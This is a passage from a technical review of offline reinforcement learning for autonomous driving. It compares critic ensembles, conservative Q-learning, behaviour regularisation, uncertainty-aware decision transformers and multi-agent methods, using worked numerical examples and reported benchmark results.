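On the simpler running and hopping tasks, increasing the number of critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference to MSG's performance. For recordings that contained only expert behaviour, Ghasemipour and colleagues added a term that directly lowers the values of the policy's own actions, because critics trained without examples of poor actions have little basis for predicting what those actions lead to. Ordinary traffic logs are probably closer to this case than to the mazes, since most recorded drivers are competent.

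Shared targets remain common. *GEM* (2026) trains all its critics on one target and uses the lowest value. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) also use a shared target and take the minimum, but they subtract the critics' standard deviation from the target as well. They added this penalty to TD3+BC, an offline method that already keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. With the best penalty weight for each kind of data, the average score rose by 11.8 per cent on random recordings, 4.3 per cent on medium-quality recordings and 6.5 per cent on expert recordings.

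These gains seem to conflict with the earlier result, in which a shared lower bound with four critics did worse than a single critic on similar tasks. The difference may arise because TD3+BC's imitation term keeps the policy away from actions for which the shared target would do damage. Soffair and Katz also found that their penalty reduced the critics' disagreement, but critics trained on the same target can agree on a wrong value, so this does not show that the values became more accurate. *BCPPO* (2026), which presents a method for learning under safety constraints, acknowledges that critics with common targets are not independent, even if they start from different weights and train on different samples, and that their variance alone does not establish that they can detect unfamiliar situations.

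### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of unrecorded actions without estimating uncertainty. In the form that Guillen-Perez used for driving, the critic minimises

α × [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + Bellman error

averaged over the recorded states s and actions a_rec, where α is the penalty weight. The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest value among all actions, so minimising it mainly pushes down the actions that the critic rates highest. The next term pushes the recorded actions back up.

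In the car-following example from the first section, the critic's estimates were 7.1 for easing off, 7.8 for gentle braking and 9.5 for hard acceleration. The penalty pushes each action's estimate down in proportion to the action's share of the sum of exp Q, and up in proportion to its share of the recordings.

| Action | Share of exp Q | Share of recordings | Net push on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
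| Ease off | 7% | 82% | +75 |
| Brake gently | 14% | 18% | +4 |
| Accelerate hard | 79% | 0% | −79 |

The recordings contain nothing to pull the estimate for hard acceleration back up, so it falls until the policy no longer chooses it.

CQL also distorts the comparison between recorded actions. Suppose hard acceleration can be ignored, and easing off and gentle braking have their true values of 7.0 and 8.0. Gentle braking then has 73 per cent of the total exp Q but only 18 per cent of the recordings, so the penalty lowers its value and raises that of easing off. If the Bellman error is the average squared distance from the true values, easing off gets a higher value than braking once α exceeds about 0.95. As α grows further, the critic comes to rank actions by how often drivers took them.

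Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this side effect with a second network that estimates how common an action is in the data. They penalised only the less common actions, which raised CQL's average score on 15 simulated robot datasets from 66.7 to 75.9.

The best driving evidence for CQL is the comparison by Guillen-Perez described in the first section, in which CQL succeeded about three times as often as the best imitation policy. Better networks had already improved imitation, but by far fewer percentage points. Imitation succeeded in 5.2 per cent of scenes with a simple network that took all its inputs as one long list, 11.5 per cent with a network that processed cars, lanes and route separately, and 17.3 per cent with the transformer design that the CQL policy also used.

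It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the conservative term. Guillen-Perez set α to 10 and reported no results for other values or for reinforcement learning without the term. Early training runs diverged, but the final version also had filtered data, normalised inputs and a redesigned reward. At least 41 per cent of the CQL policy's drives failed without the vehicle colliding or leaving the road. Excessive caution is one possible cause, but the results don't break these failures down. The imitation policy failed this way even more often, in at least 51 per cent of drives.

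### Staying close to recorded or expert driving

Behaviour regularisation leaves the critic alone and restricts the policy. In its simplest form, training maximises

Q(s, π(s)) − α × distance between π(s) and the recorded action

A common measure of distance is the behaviour cloning loss. The policy can exploit the critic's errors if the weight α on this loss is small, but a very large α turns it into a cloned policy, whose small errors build up as described in the first section. If the recorded driving is bad, the policy learns to copy it. The method also treats every departure from the data alike, so it discourages a good but rare manoeuvre as much as a dangerous one.

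That last problem matters for Noguchi and Yamamoto, who deliberately filled their dataset with noisy and failed driving. Their policy chooses among 4,096 possible paths using camera images. Instead of the recorded action, they regularise it towards a pseudo-expert action. The program finds the two points on the human driver's original route that are nearest to the car, interpolates between the paths the driver took from there, and picks the most similar of the 4,096 paths, a_E. Training maximises

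A(s, a) log π(a | s) + α log π(a_E | s)

where a is an action drawn from the policy and the advantage A(s, a) is the action's Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. The first term makes better-than-average actions more likely, and the second makes the pseudo-expert action more likely.

Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the policies in closed loop in a photorealistic simulator built from real recordings. They used 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones, in which another vehicle approaches from the side or front, or stops in the car's path. All the policies below use the same network, VADv2.

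| Training | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of the pseudo-expert only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL, cloning recorded actions | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL, cloning the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same, with random driving in the data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

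Offline reinforcement learning with the pseudo-expert did better than pseudo-expert imitation on all three measures. The policy that cloned the recorded actions had the fewest collisions in dangerous scenes but completed only 16 per cent of the route. Noguchi and Yamamoto call it overly conservative, but that is only part of the explanation, because it also collided in 69 per cent of ordinary scenes. Even their preferred policy collided in about half of the ordinary scenes.

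The choice of recordings had as much effect as the regularisation. Adding random driving to the data produced a policy that covered most of the route but rarely avoided a hazard. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that the critic assigns a high value to driving straight on when the alternatives in the data are random swerves.

They also varied α. Without the cloning term, the policy collided in 87.3 per cent of dangerous scenes and completed 21.6 per cent of the route in ordinary ones. With α between 0.1 and 0.4, the collision rate in dangerous scenes was 28 to 36 per cent. At α = 1 it rose to 48.8 per cent. The pseudo-expert may partly explain this rise, because the program selects its path from the car's position and ignores where other vehicles are at that moment. A strong pull towards this path could steer the car into a hazard. These differences are uncertain, as there were only 20 dangerous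 scenes and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

*Beyond Policy Support* combines a lower confidence bound with behaviour regularisation. Its system has a cloning term, a penalty for paths that are rare in the logs, and a penalty for paths that are rare in combination with what the surrounding traffic did. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, cloning scored 68.2 on a set of hard city scenes, offline reinforcement learning without the two penalties scored 70.1, and the full system scored 72.9. On randomly chosen scenes, the respective scores were 82.7, 83.0 and 86.3. With non-reactive traffic, offline reinforcement learning without the two penalties did slightly worse than cloning on two of three test sets. Selim and colleagues did not test the system without the lower bound, so these gains don't show whether using the critics' disagreement helped.

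### Whether the uncertainty estimate is worth its cost

No driving study has compared critic disagreement, CQL and behaviour regularisation on the same recordings, so the evidence has to come from simulated robots. Wang and colleagues ran three methods on the same 15 datasets, with and without their network that exempts common actions. The methods included PBRL, which penalises critic disagreement, and MCQ, which, like CQL, doesn't estimate uncertainty but lowers the values of unrecorded actions more gently than CQL does.

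| Method | Average score | With common actions exempted |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| PBRL | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| MCQ | 78.8 | 83.0 |

Critic disagreement did better than CQL's penalty, but more than half of its lead disappeared when both methods exempted common actions. MCQ did better than both, so a well-chosen general penalty can make up for the missing uncertainty estimate. In scores that Upadhyay collected from published reports on nine datasets, the ensemble method EDAC averaged 92.9, compared with 89.7 for ReBRAC, a refined form of behaviour regularisation. The maze results are the strongest case for using independent critics, because the policy there had to combine pieces of many recorded routes.

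A small ensemble can train faster than CQL. In the MSG experiments, training with four critics ran at 64 per cent of the speed of training with one, while CQL ran at 27 per cent. With 64 critics, the speed fell to 11 per cent. Soffair and Katz found a smaller slowdown for CQL, which took about 20 per cent longer to train than TD3+BC, and almost none for their disagreement penalty. The finished policy drives without the critics, so they add computation only during training. This matters more for camera-based driving, where each separate critic may need a large image network. In the MSG experiments, sharing most layers among the 64 critics raised the speed to 88 per cent, but these ensembles failed on the harder mazes with most settings.

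For ordinary traffic logs, the evidence favours starting with CQL or behaviour regularisation, which researchers have compared with imitation learning on driving data. Independent critics look more promising for logs that include varied and imperfect driving, because they can learn from it what poor actions lead to.

If the penalty is too strong, CQL and behaviour regularisation both move the policy towards what drivers did most often, producing roughly an imitation policy, which is poor but predictable. A strong disagreement penalty can instead favour an unrecorded action on which the critics happen to agree. Upadhyay's method subtracts disagreement from the estimated values of states. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on one walking dataset, but from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping dataset, less than half of what behaviour cloning achieves there. Choosing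 the weight separately for each dataset gave an average of 59.4 over four datasets, compared with 57.7 without this penalty. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

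## Uncertainty about what other road users will do

The outcome of a manoeuvre at a junction depends partly on what other drivers decide in the next few seconds. Even unlimited recordings of traffic would not make those decisions fully predictable, so much of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Most of the simulated robots in the last two sections move deterministically, so a penalty on the total variance could work well for them. In traffic, the designer has to decide how each kind of uncertainty should count towards the penalty.

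### Two junctions

A car at a busy junction can either turn left across oncoming traffic or drive straight on and take a longer route. The recordings contain thousands of examples of this junction. In nine out of ten left turns, the car waits for a gap, and the return is 5. In the tenth, an oncoming driver stops and lets it through at once, and the return is 15. The longer route always has a return of 4.5.

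At a second junction, also well recorded, the light has just turned green. Setting off at once returns 10 in 49 cases out of 50. In the remaining case, a crossing driver runs the red light and hits the car, and the return is −40. Pausing to check the crossing road first always returns 8.5. The table shows both choices with a penalty weight λ of 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Average return | Total standard deviation | Ensemble disagreement | Average minus total | Average minus disagreement |
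|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Take the longer route | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Set off at once | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| Check first | 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

A penalty on total uncertainty makes the car avoid the left turn, even though the worse outcome of turning is better than taking the longer route. The outcomes vary because the turn occasionally goes better than usual, and the penalty applies to this variation as it would to any other.

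With a penalty on disagreement alone, the car handles the left turn correctly but sets off immediately at the green light, where it is hit one time in 50. The training data include enough red-light runners that the networks give similar estimates of this risk, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

The average return already includes the crash. If the designer changed the crash's return from −40 to −70, setting off at once would be worth 8.4, so the car would check first even without a penalty on variance. The car's caution would then depend on the designer choosing the right return for a crash and on the model predicting the rare outcome, which a model that outputs only the most likely future fails to do because it leaves out the red-light runner.

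Comparing the worst outcomes gives the right answer at both junctions, since 5 is better than 4.5 and 8.5 is better than −40. On a real road, though, almost every action except standing still has some conceivable bad outcome, and a planner that considers enough futures will find it.

### Planning over sampled futures

UMBRELLA (Diehl et al., 2021; journal version 2023) represents the randomness in other drivers' behavior with the same kind of latent variable as MPUR. Diehl and colleagues argue that earlier model-based methods often neglected this randomness. In the left-turn example, the oncoming car might keep its speed under one draw of the variable and slow down under another. The planner compares action sequences in these sampled futures.

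Testing each sequence in too few futures can mislead any planner of this kind. Suppose that turning at once works in half of the futures and causes a collision in the other half. If the planner tried eight slightly different versions of the turn, each in a single future of its own, and took the best result, it would find a successful turn 99.6 per cent of the time. It would be choosing a version that happened to get a favourable future, much as a policy that maximises a critic's estimate chooses actions that the critic happens to overestimate. Testing each version in many futures and averaging the results avoids this.

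### Returns that came from luck

A decision transformer turns offline reinforcement learning into sequence prediction. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives the recent states and actions along with the return, which is the total reward that followed in the recording, and learns to output the recorded action. To drive with it, the designer enters a high target return, and the network outputs the action that went with such returns in the data. The method has no critic that could overestimate the value of an action, but it is optimistic in a different way.

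Suppose that at the left turn, one recorded driver in ten dashes across in front of an oncoming car. Nine times out of ten the oncoming driver brakes and the return is 10. Otherwise there is a crash and the return is −40, so dashing is worth 5 on average. The other recorded drivers wait, for a return of 8. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained network outputs an action a with probability

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

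where R is the target return. Waiting never returned 10, so for a target of 10 the network dashes every time. More recordings would not change this, and an ensemble of such networks would not disagree, because all of them correctly predict which action preceded a return of 10.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*, proposed a method called UNREST that finds the moments at which luck decided the return. It trains two networks to predict the distribution of the return. One receives the states and actions up to the previous step, and the other also receives the new state, which reveals what the other road users just did. The uncertainty at step t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions:

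u = KL( p(R | history, new state) ‖ p(R | history) )

Its average over the possible new states is the conditional mutual information between the transition and the return, which measures how much seeing the transition reduces uncertainty about the return.

In the example, the return of a driver who has started to dash has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the new state shows whether the oncoming car is braking, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 around a mean of either 10 or −40. For normal distributions, the divergence is about 3.5 if the car brakes and 7.9 if it does not. The average is about 3.9, which equals log(15/0.3), the logarithm of the factor by which the standard deviation shrank. On an empty road, where a new state might reduce the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.30, the average divergence is about 0.1.

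UNREST marks every step with a value above 3 as uncertain. An uncertain stretch begins at the first marked step and ends after about two seconds without another marked step. Within the stretch, UNREST replaces the return with a placeholder, so the network imitates the recorded drivers. Nine in ten of those drivers waited, so waiting becomes the most likely action. Elsewhere, the network receives the reward up to the next uncertain stretch and the number of steps until that stretch begins.

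Shortening the return in this way relies on two observations that Li and colleagues made about their driving data. Returns over the next 1,000 steps were harder to predict than returns over the next 100, and the recorded sequences that did best over 100 steps also did nearly as well over 1,000. They also give a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average gap between the target return and the return the policy achieves over h steps is at most

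δ (1/α + 2) h²

where δ is the highest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome and α is the smallest probability with which the recorded driving achieves the target. With δ = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the gap over 20 steps is at most 4.8 out of a possible 20. Over 100 steps the bound is 120, which is more than the highest possible return and therefore useless.

Unlike MPUR, UNREST also uses its uncertainty estimate while driving. At each step, the program finds the five recorded states most similar to the current one and averages their uncertainty. If the average is high, the placeholder replaces the target return. This works for familiar kinds of randomness, such as a traffic light that is about to change. But the program also finds five nearest states for a situation unlike anything in the recordings, and if their average uncertainty is low, it keeps the target return and drives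 no more cautiously than usual.

Li and colleagues trained UNREST on 30 hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot. Some of the other cars drove aggressively and some cautiously, and the controlled car could not tell in advance which were which. The table gives results in a town and weather conditions absent from the training data, with the standard deviation over three random seeds. A higher infraction score means fewer infractions, and the driving score combines safety with progress.

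| Method | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 77.1 ± 7.8 | 47.0 ± 4.8 |
| Decision transformer | 47.6 ± 1.2 | 81.8 ± 4.9 | 47.3 ± 3.4 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 50.7 ± 2.8 | 78.7 ± 5.2 | 57.7 ± 5.0 |
| SPLT | 56.4 ± 6.1 | 48.2 ± 9.7 | 70.7 ± 8.3 |
| UNREST | 62.9 ± 4.0 | 90.0 ± 6.0 | 62.9 ± 3.8 |
| CARLA autopilot | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 77.5 ± 1.6 |

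SPLT plans for the worst transitions that its model predicts. It had the best infraction score of the learned methods. However, it completed less than half of the route, and only 37 per cent in the training town, because comparing worst outcomes led it to stand still in many scenes.

UNREST's 15-point lead over the ordinary decision transformer is large compared with the spreads, but its 6.5-point lead over SPLT is less certain with only three seeds. When Li and colleagues switched off the uncertainty check during driving, the driving and infraction scores fell substantially, so caution at uncertain moments seems to matter. UNREST learns this caution from the recorded driver, here a rule-based autopilot, so it would also learn to dash across junctions if the recorded drivers often did.

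### Giving uncertain moments more weight

UNREST removes the return from uncertain moments. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, instead keep the return everywhere and give uncertain moments more weight in training, to stop frequent, easy situations from dominating it.

Training has two stages. An ordinary decision transformer, the teacher, learns from the recordings, and its weights then stay fixed. For each recorded moment, the program computes the entropy of the teacher's probabilities for five actions: accelerating, slowing down, keeping speed and changing lane to either side. The entropy is

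H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The entropy H of the teacher's action probabilities is zero if one action has a probability of 1, and log 5, or about 1.61, if all five are equally likely. A second network with the same design, the student, then learns from the same data. Each moment's loss is weighted in proportion to H^β, and β is set so that the loss at the moment with the highest entropy gets 1.3 times the weight of the loss at the moment with the lowest.

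In a simulated roundabout, the student reached its exit in 98.75 per cent of drives and collided in 1.25 per cent. The ordinary decision transformer reached the exit in 94 per cent and collided in 6 per cent. The spreads that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with 400 test drives per method, which would mean 5 collisions for the student and 24 for the decision transformer. Chance alone would not explain that difference between these two trained networks, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the results vary when training is repeated. Conservative Q-learning, which did well in the comparison by Guillen-Perez, reached the exit in only 14 per cent of drives. The training data here were 5,400 near-optimal runs by a search program, so the critic had few bad outcomes to learn from.

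The reweighting may not explain the improvement. In test drives, the ordinary transformer's entropy ranged from 1.14 to 1.47 but averaged 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the training data look similar, nearly all moments get almost the same weight, and only a few get noticeably more. Those few might be the critical ones, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the reweighting helps, for example by training a second network with equal weights.

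The paper calls the entropy a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is doubtful. If expert drivers choose either lane of a roundabout equally often, the teacher's entropy stays high no matter how many recordings it trains on. The conclusion also describes a policy that chooses safer manoeuvres when it is less certain, but in the method as described, the entropy only sets the weights during training, and the finished policy always takes the most probable action.

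### Common paths in rare combinations

Behaviour regularisation checks only the car's own path. That path can be common in the recordings but rare in combination with what the surrounding traffic was doing. Selim and colleagues call this interaction distribution shift. Their method, Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), measures this shift separately and penalises it.

Take 1,000 recordings of the same scene at the left turn, again with invented numbers.

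| | Oncoming car slows | Oncoming car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car turns | 450 | 5 |
| Car waits | 50 | 495 |

In one of these recordings, the car waited and the oncoming car kept its speed. The policy proposes to turn instead. Drivers turned in 455 of the 1,000 cases, but almost never while the oncoming car kept its speed.

Let e be the recorded path of the car, ê the path that the policy proposes, and a the recorded movement of the surrounding traffic. Selim and colleagues define the lost support as

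log [ p(e, a | s) / p(ê, a | s) ]

which in the example is log(495/5), or about 4.6. The probability of a pair equals the probability of the path times the probability of the traffic's movement given that path, so p(e, a | s) = p(e | s) × p(a | s, e). Replacing both probabilities in this way splits the logarithm into two terms:

lost support = log [ p(e | s) / p(ê | s) ] + log [ p(a | s, e) / p(a | s, ê) ]

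The first term, the ego part, depends only on the ego car's own path. Here it is log(545/455), or about 0.2. The second term, the interaction part, is about 4.4, because the oncoming car kept its speed in 91 per cent of cases where the ego car waited and 1.1 per cent of cases where the ego car turned. A method that checked only the ego car's path would have found almost nothing wrong.

Counting combinations of path and traffic does not work with real recordings. Each path in ICDP has 32 points over 3.2 seconds, and the traffic consists of up to 48 other road users, so no combination occurs twice. Selim and colleagues therefore train two classifiers, which only have to distinguish recorded examples from artificial ones.

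The joint classifier receives a path and the traffic's movement. Its positive examples are recorded pairs of the two, and its negative examples combine a path proposed by the policy with the traffic recorded in the same scene. The ego classifier receives only the path and distinguishes recorded paths from those same proposed paths.

A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds learns, at best, the probability p₊/(p₊ + p₋) that an example is recorded, where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two kinds. The logarithm of its odds is then log(p₊/p₋). If the policy proposes paths with probability ν(e | s), the two scores are

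joint score = log [ p(e, a | s) / ( ν(e | s) p(a | s) ) ]

ego score = log [ p(e | s) / ν(e | s) ]

Subtracting the second from the first removes ν, because both classifiers use the same proposals, and leaves log [ p(a | s, e) / p(a | s) ]. The program calculates this difference for the recorded path and for the proposed one. Subtracting one result from the other removes p(a | s) and leaves exactly the interaction part.

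If the policy in the example proposes turning 80 per cent of the time, perfect classifiers would give these scores when the oncoming car keeps its speed.

| Path | Joint score | Ego score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (recorded) | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Turn (proposed) | −4.38 | −0.56 | −3.82 |

The gap between 0.60 and −3.82 is about 4.4, as before. The result is exact only for perfect classifiers, and Selim and colleagues do not report how close the trained classifiers are to perfect.

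The policy itself is a diffusion model, which produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. It first learns by behaviour cloning and then maximises

Q_LCB − 0.3 × ego penalty − max(0, interaction part − tolerance) − cloning loss

where Q_LCB is the lower confidence bound of five critics. Training needs no prediction of how other drivers would respond, because the traffic's movement always comes from the recording. The penalty therefore discourages the policy from turning in the hope that the oncoming driver will brake. It also discourages turns for which that driver would in fact have braked.

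The interaction part measures how rare a combination is, not how dangerous it is. Suppose the recorded driver turned while the oncoming car slowed, and the policy proposes to wait instead. Waiting is harmless, but drivers rarely waited when the oncoming car slowed, so the interaction part is about 2.4. The critics have to distinguish a rare combination that wastes a few seconds from one that ends in a crash.

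ICDP accounts for known danger, such as the red-light runner, only through the average reward. A collision gives a reward of −5, and no rewards follow it. If every perfectly driven tenth of a second earned 1, then with the discount factor of 0.99, perfect driving would earn 100 in total, and standing still for half a second would lose about 4.9. With these terms alone, a policy that maximised the average reward would take a collision risk of up to about 4.7 per cent to save that half second. The reward also includes deductions for near-collisions, which lower the average reward for taking such a risk.

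### What the interaction constraint added

For their controlled comparison, Selim and colleagues trained three policies with the same network on the same 741,172 recorded transitions from nuPlan. The scores are out of 100 and include the standard deviation over ten checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved every 2,000 training steps.

| Test scenes | Traffic | Behaviour cloning | Offline RL without the constraint | ICDP |
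|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Non-reactive | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.7 | 91.3 ± 1.9 |
| Validation | Reactive | 82.4 ± 1.1 | 83.4 ± 2.1 | 84.3 ± 2.0 |
| Hard | Non-reactive | 78.42 ± 0.69 | 78.75 ± 0.75 | 78.34 ± 1.03 |
| Hard | Reactive | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 72.87 ± 2.01 |
| Random | Non-reactive | 91.98 ± 0.62 | 90.74 ± 0.70 | 93.33 ± 0.85 |
| Random | Reactive | 82.71 ± 0.53 | 83.02 ± 1.08 | 86.34 ± 1.18 |

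On hard scenes with reactive traffic, ICDP scored 2.8 points more than offline reinforcement learning without the constraint, but it gained nothing when the traffic was non-reactive. ICDP improved most clearly on random scenes, where it scored higher in both kinds of traffic by more than the spreads. On the validation scenes, the differences are about as large as the spreads or smaller.

These spreads probably understate the uncertainty, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. A run with a different random seed could differ by more.

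Selim and colleagues attribute the gains in reactive traffic to better interaction, but the results on hard scenes only partly fit that explanation. The penalty measures a path against the recorded movement of the traffic. Non-reactive tests replay exactly that movement, so a benefit should have appeared there too.

Other tests varied single parts of ICDP. An interaction weight of 1 gave better results than lower or higher weights. The average score rose as the classifiers received information about more surrounding road users, up to 48, then fell slightly with 64, from 82.40 to 81.97. These results suggest that the traffic information improves performance beyond what the penalty on the car's own path achieves.

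On InterPlan, a benchmark of scenes with more difficult interactions, ICDP scored 62.7 overall, just above the 61.8 of the best earlier planner in the comparison. It scored higher when pedestrians crossed unexpectedly (51.1 against 43.6) but much lower when going around an obstacle (51.8 against 73.0). A penalty on rare paths and combinations could explain the low obstacle score, because drivers seldom leave their lane to pass something. Selim and colleagues did not run the unconstrained version on InterPlan, so the results cannot confirm this.

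They also drove a full-size truck with ICDP on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed another vehicle, handled overtaking situations and drove through bends without other traffic nearby. These trials show that the policy can control a real truck, but there were no scores and no comparison with a policy trained without the constraint.

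## Training several vehicles together and letting each drive alone

ICDP controls one vehicle and takes the movements of all the others from the recordings. This does not work when a designer trains several vehicles at once, because every vehicle's policy changes during training and the vehicles soon stop interacting as they did in the data.

The usual approach for vehicles that exchange data by radio is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, a central critic receives the state of the whole road section and the joint action, which is the set of actions all the vehicles take at one moment. On the road, each vehicle's policy receives only that vehicle's own observations, which are its position, its speed and the traffic within range of its sensors and radio. The critic is used only in training, so it can use information that the vehicles lack on the road.

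### Familiar actions in an unfamiliar combination

Suppose two connected cars, A and B, reach a merging point at the same time. The table shows invented counts of what they did in 1,000 recorded merges.

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0 | 480 |
| A yields | 480 | 40 |

If one car goes and the other yields, their shared return is 10. If both yield, they lose time and the return is 4. If both go, they collide and the return is −40, but the recordings contain no such case.

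Each car went in 48 per cent of the merges, so going is common in both cars' recordings. A method that compares each car's action only with that car's own recordings does not flag the case where both go at once, although that joint action is out of distribution.

Training each car separately on its own data leads to the collision. Whenever A went, B yielded, so going always returned 10 in A's data. Yielding returned about 9.5 on average, because B sometimes yielded too. The same holds for B, so both policies learn to go. Imitation causes fewer collisions but is still dangerous. If nothing in the cars' observations shows which should go first, two cloned policies each go 48 per cent of the time, and both go in 23 per cent of merges.

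Jiang and Lu (2021) explain the general cause in *Offline Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent's data reflect how the other agents behaved during recording, not how they will behave after training. This can mislead agents even when the data contain every combination of actions. In Jiang and Lu's example, two agents each choose between two actions, and the best joint action has a reward of 6. Agent 2 chose its part of that joint action in 40 per cent of the recorded cases, so agent 1's part has an average return of 3.0, against 3.4 for its other action. The agents settle on a joint action with a reward of 5. A critic that received both agents' actions could have found the best joint action.

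The problem grows with the number of vehicles. If each of ten vehicles independently takes an action that is familiar for its situation 90 per cent of the time, all ten do so at once about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). To raise that to 90 per cent, each vehicle would have to take familiar actions about 99 per cent of the time. Even then, the familiar actions could form an unfamiliar combination, as at the merge. With only three possible actions per vehicle, ten vehicles have 59,049 joint actions in every state, and no set of recordings covers them all.

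### Splitting the value among the vehicles

Value decomposition writes the central critic as a sum with one part for each agent. Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues (2024), in *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used it for drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. In their version every drone knows the full state. Eldeeb and Alves (2025), in *Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making*, wrote each part in terms of what one agent observes:

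Q(s, a) = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Q_I(o_I, a_I)

Here oᵢ and aᵢ are the observation and action of agent i. Training fits the sum to the shared reward, so the agents learn together. Afterwards each agent keeps its own Qᵢ and takes the action with the highest value, without needing anything from the others.

As a guard against unrecorded actions, Eldeeb and Alves add the penalty from conservative Q-learning once for each agent. The loss, averaged over the recordings, is

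½ (Bellman error of the sum)² + α Σᵢ [ log Σₐ exp Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − Qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) ]

The penalty covers each agent's own actions but not their combinations, and summing the agents' values does not correct this at the merge. To fit the three recorded combinations exactly, the sum must assign both cars going a value of 10 + 10 − 4 = 16, so the critic assigns the collision the highest value of all. The penalty lowers each car's value for going, and a strong enough penalty makes both cars yield. Because the data are the same for both cars, no penalty weight makes exactly one of them go. For that, the cars need different observations. If A's observations show that it is slightly ahead, its value for going can be high while B's is low.

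Eldeeb and Alves tested two drones in 100 new environments, each with a risk region to avoid. The violation rate was 12.2 per cent with central training and 13.3 per cent when each drone trained separately. Starting from initial weights learned from several other environments lowered these rates to 3.8 and 4.2 per cent, a much larger reduction than central training produced.

### Penalising one vehicle at a time

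A critic that takes the joint action as input can give the collision a low value without lowering the value of going in general. The simplest way to make such a critic conservative is to treat all the vehicles as one agent. Training then lowers the value of the joint action the current policies would take and raises the values of recorded joint actions.

Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this penalty becomes far too strong as the number of agents grows. Its strength depends on how much more often the policy takes an action than the recorded agents did. Suppose each agent's policy always takes an action that makes up half of that agent's recorded actions. The measure of this difference is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for one agent, but 1/0.5¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 for ten agents that acted independently in the data.

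Their own method, CFCQL, changes one agent's action at a time and keeps the recorded actions of all the others. Its penalty is

α [ Σᵢ λᵢ E(Q with aᵢ from agent i's policy, the rest recorded) − E(Q of the recorded joint action) ]

where E stands for the average over the recordings and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The measure of difference is now a weighted average over the agents, so with ten agents it stays at 1. Shao and colleagues can set the λᵢ so that the agents whose policies have moved furthest from the data count most.

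Suppose both policies have learned to go at the merge. The table compares the two penalties, with λ = ½ for each car. As in the earlier conservative Q-learning example, the push is the difference between two shares, in percentage points.

| Joint action | Share of recordings | Push, whole joint action | Push, one car at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | 0% | −100 | −48 |
| A goes, B yields | 48% | +48 | +22 |
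| B goes, A yields | 48% | +48 | +22 |
| Both yield | 4% | +4 | +4 |

The milder penalty still lowers the value of the collision and raises the values of the safe merges, but only if the critic can represent the difference. CFCQL's central critic for continuous actions can represent it. For discrete actions, CFCQL combines the agents' separate values through a network called QMIX, whose output never falls when one agent's value rises. If such a critic assigns a higher value to one car going than to both yielding, it cannot assign a lower value to both going than to one going. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this version fails on tasks whose values cannot be broken down by agent in this way.

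Their experiments support the claim about excessive caution. In a task where agents spread out evenly along a line, the joint penalty's results got much worse as the number of agents increased, while CFCQL's stayed roughly level. In a StarCraft battle of five units against six, with expert data, CFCQL won 84 per cent of games and the joint penalty won 1 per cent. Behaviour cloning won 82 per cent, so CFCQL had little advantage over imitation on expert data. On data of mixed quality, CFCQL won 76 per cent and cloning won 21 per cent. The guarantees assume that the recorded agents acted independently of each other, but drivers at a merge do not.

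### Replacing part of the joint action

CFCQL's Bellman target still contains the actions that all the agents' current policies would take in the next state. Jin and Montana, in *Partial Action Replacement*, change the target itself. In their method, SPaCQL, k randomly chosen agents act according to their current policies in the next state, and the others keep their recorded actions. The program does this for every k from 1 to the number of agents, n, and mixes the results:

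target = r + γ Σₖ wₖ minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′ₖ), with wₖ = (1/uₖ) / (1/u₁ + … + 1/uₙ)

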